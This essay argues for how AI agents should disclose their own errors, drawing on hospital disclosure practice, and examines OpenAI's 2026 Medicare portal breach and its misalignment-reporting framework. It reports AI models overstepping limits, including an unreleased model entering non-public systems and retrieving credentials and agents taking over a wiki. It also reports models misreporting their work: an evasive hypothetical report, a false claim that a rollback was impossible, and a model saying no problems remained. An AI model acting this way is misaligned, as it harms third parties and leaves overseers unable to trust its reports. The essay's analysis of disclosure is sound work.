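Suppose the owner of a hair salon has a list of 2,400 customers and asks an agent to add 180 new phone numbers from a spreadsheet. The agent matches the rows by surname instead of customer number. It updates the right 180 customers but also gives 312 other customers someone else's number. It notices the mistake when it counts 492 changed records instead of 180. By then the salon's software has sent nine appointment reminders to the wrong people.

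An agent might write an evasive report: "The phone number update is complete. Some records required additional reconciliation due to inconsistencies in the source data. A backup is available if you notice any discrepancies." The owner would probably think the job was done. The agent has blamed a spreadsheet that had nothing wrong with it and left the owner to discover the error, perhaps when a customer misses an appointment.

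A plain report covers what patients ask for after a medical error. The wording in this table is an illustration, not a tested script.

| What the agent writes | What it gives the user |
|---|---|
| "I replaced 312 customers' phone numbers with other people's." | A clear statement that an error occurred and who made it |
| "Nine reminders have already gone to the wrong people. More go out at 2 p.m., so please pause them now." | What the error means for the user, and the most urgent step |
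| "I matched the rows by surname instead of customer number." | What happened and why |
| "Last night's backup has the old numbers for 300 of them. Your staff changed the other 12 this morning, and I haven't found a copy." | What is recoverable and what may not be |
| "I haven't restored anything yet. Shall I restore those 300?" | A repair that the owner controls |
| "The import now stops if it would change more records than the spreadsheet contains." | A step to prevent a repeat |
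| "I'm sorry. Support can discuss any costs, and I've attached a list of every change." | An apology, and a route to someone who can compensate |

The agent reports the error first because users may not read to the end. It asks before restoring the numbers because a hasty repair could cause a second loss. For example, restoring the whole backup would also erase the 180 correct updates and everything the staff did that morning. The agent writes that it hasn't found a copy of the last 12 numbers rather than claiming they are gone for good. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

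A promise to be more careful next time would be a poor substitute for the check on the import, because the check will still be in place for the next job and the agent may not remember this one.

### Which small slips can go unreported?

An agent that mistypes a command, gets an error message and corrects the command a second later doesn't need to tell anyone. If it reported every such slip, the message about the 312 phone numbers could end up below 40 trivial ones.

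A rough rule is to compare the expected loss from silence with the cost of the user's attention. Let *p* be the chance that the slip still matters, *L* the loss if the user isn't told, and *c* the cost of reading about it. The agent should report the slip when

*pL* > *c*.

If a line takes ten seconds to read and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, *c* is about 17 cents. A slip with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 loss has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the agent should mention it. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would be half a cent, and a log entry would be enough. The true value of *c* rises as messages pile up, because users stop reading them.

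The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and an agent that made a mistake may be wrong about having fixed it. Set conditions are safer than relying on that estimate. The agent can log a slip without telling the user if it has confirmed that it completely reversed the slip, nobody else saw or acted on the result, and the slip didn't affect the user's money, data or decisions. It must also have stayed within its permissions. If it deleted a file it was told not to touch, it should tell the user even if it restored the file perfectly, because the user needs to know that it broke a rule.

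Users may want different thresholds, as people in the Saudi survey did. An operator could let each user choose a level of detail, as long as nobody can turn off reports of serious losses or forbidden actions.

### Policies on paper and formulaic reports

An American hospital can truthfully say it has a disclosure program even if it uses the program for only a few injured patients. An AI developer could likewise publish a policy and apply it to only a few cases, though this comparison too is an inference. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes how the company will investigate and disclose cases in which its models depart from their intended goals or limits. OpenAI released six reports with it, including one about models that hid mistakes from users.

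According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it publicly. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish every odd output, which is reasonable, and it warns that the six reports don't show how often such behavior occurs. But without knowing how often it occurs, outsiders can't tell what share of incidents the company discloses.

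An AI company's disclosure policy is easier to test than a hospital's. A researcher can plant the same mistake in 1,000 agent runs and count the honest reports, whereas it would be unethical to injure patients to see how many the staff would tell. If about half the reports were honest, the margin of error would be around 3 percentage points. The result would apply only to that version of the model, since Feng and colleagues found that repeating the same training could make a model more honest or less honest.

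Hospital experts also fear that a duty to report will produce reports that satisfy the rule but give the patient little information. This is mostly a prediction for hospitals, but one small test provides more direct evidence for agents. When Rocchia required GPT-5.6 Sol to list unresolved problems, the model usually wrote that there were none, although one remained.

Hospital staff may fill in a form badly because they are busy or afraid. A model isn't short of time, but it may also fill in a form badly if a grader rewards it for one that looks complete.

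### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An agent's honesty is of little use to people outside the conversation if its developer doesn't pass the information on. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the answer and got into non-public parts of a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

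Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government later released.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
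| September 11 | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. Under CANDOR, a hospital aims to talk to the patient within an hour. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to regulators, or two days for the most severe incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Those deadlines may not have applied to this incident, but they show what lawmakers consider feasible.

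OpenAI said it spent the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hospitals have long given the same reason for delay, and disclosure programs deal with it by holding the first conversation without waiting for the findings. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, took the same view at a parliamentary hearing in October, saying the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

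The email described fairly plainly what the model had done. But OpenAI presented it as notice of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for routine tips, so it looked less urgent than it was. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, which conflicts with its later account. It may have learned more in the meantime, or defined its terms differently. Eight days after the email, officials repeated the reassurance in a briefing for their minister. A hospital creates the same problem when it tells a family too early that there will be no lasting damage. In both cases, it would be safer to say that the checks aren't finished.

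OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Services Australia took five days to confirm the vulnerability and rated its impact as low. One of its executives also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Unlike most injured patients, an organization with an insecure website may have a reason to ask the other party to keep the problem quiet.

The hospital comparison fails in another respect, because Services Australia wasn't using OpenAI's agent. A doctor knows who the patient is, but OpenAI had to search billions of old runs to find out whom its agents had affected. It has since notified more than 100 organizations.

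OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE, that is, as something to tell other researchers about. Hospitals make a similar mistake when they file an internal report and tell the patient nothing. OpenAI had also kept quiet about agents that took over a dormant German wiki, because it judged that this wasn't a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. This shows the risk of letting the party that made the mistake decide which mistakes are too small to report.

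OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Kwon told the October hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That promise matters because the September framework sets no fixed deadline for complex cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those that involve outsiders, go to a "Large Investigation" track, as The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) explains. An incident like the one in Australia would probably go on that track.

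On November 10, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters, companies will have to report such incidents, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. However, the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

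### Could an agent's admission be used against its operator?

An AI agent's admission of a mistake can probably be used as evidence against the company that runs it, at least in some courts. Suppose a salon owner sues that company and offers as evidence the agent's message, "I replaced 312 customers' phone numbers with other people's." If an employee had written it, an American court could usually admit it as a statement by the other side. An agent's message is harder to classify because the federal rules on secondhand statements define the speaker as a person. A court might instead treat it as a machine record, like an automatic log, and ask whether it is reliable.

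The operator could fairly challenge the reliability of an agent's message admitting a mistake, since Wang and colleagues found that a model may admit to mistakes it didn't make. An agent's explanation of why it made a mistake deserves even more doubt than its account of what it did. But if the operator checked the message and sent it to the customer under its own name, the operator would have trouble disowning it later.

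Operators are unlikely to avoid responsibility for an agent's statements by arguing that the agent speaks only for itself. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). That case involved bad advice rather than an admission, and it doesn't bind other courts.

Apology laws would rarely help the operator. Many cover only health care, and most protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. A court that applied a sympathy-only law to the salon's case might exclude "I'm sorry" from evidence and admit everything else.

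The agent's admission may add little to the evidence. The owner could prove the same facts with the agent's log and the altered records, just as a scan can show that a surgeon left a sponge behind. The admission would matter most if the operator kept poor logs, so a cautious operator has an incentive to record less and have the agent write vaguely, which would be a new form of deny and defend.

Australia may try to counter that incentive by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report incidents promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The details aren't settled, and a repost on a news aggregator is weak evidence for them. Like an apology law, this would make disclosure less risky, but the government also plans penalties for companies that break the new rules. For agents' own reports, a legislature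 could borrow from Colorado's CANDOR act, which protects what the two sides say in the disclosure process but not the ordinary medical records. The agent's message would then stay out of court, but the user could still rely on the logs. The protection should apply only if the operator kept those logs and told the user promptly, because otherwise it would help companies more than the people their agents harmed.
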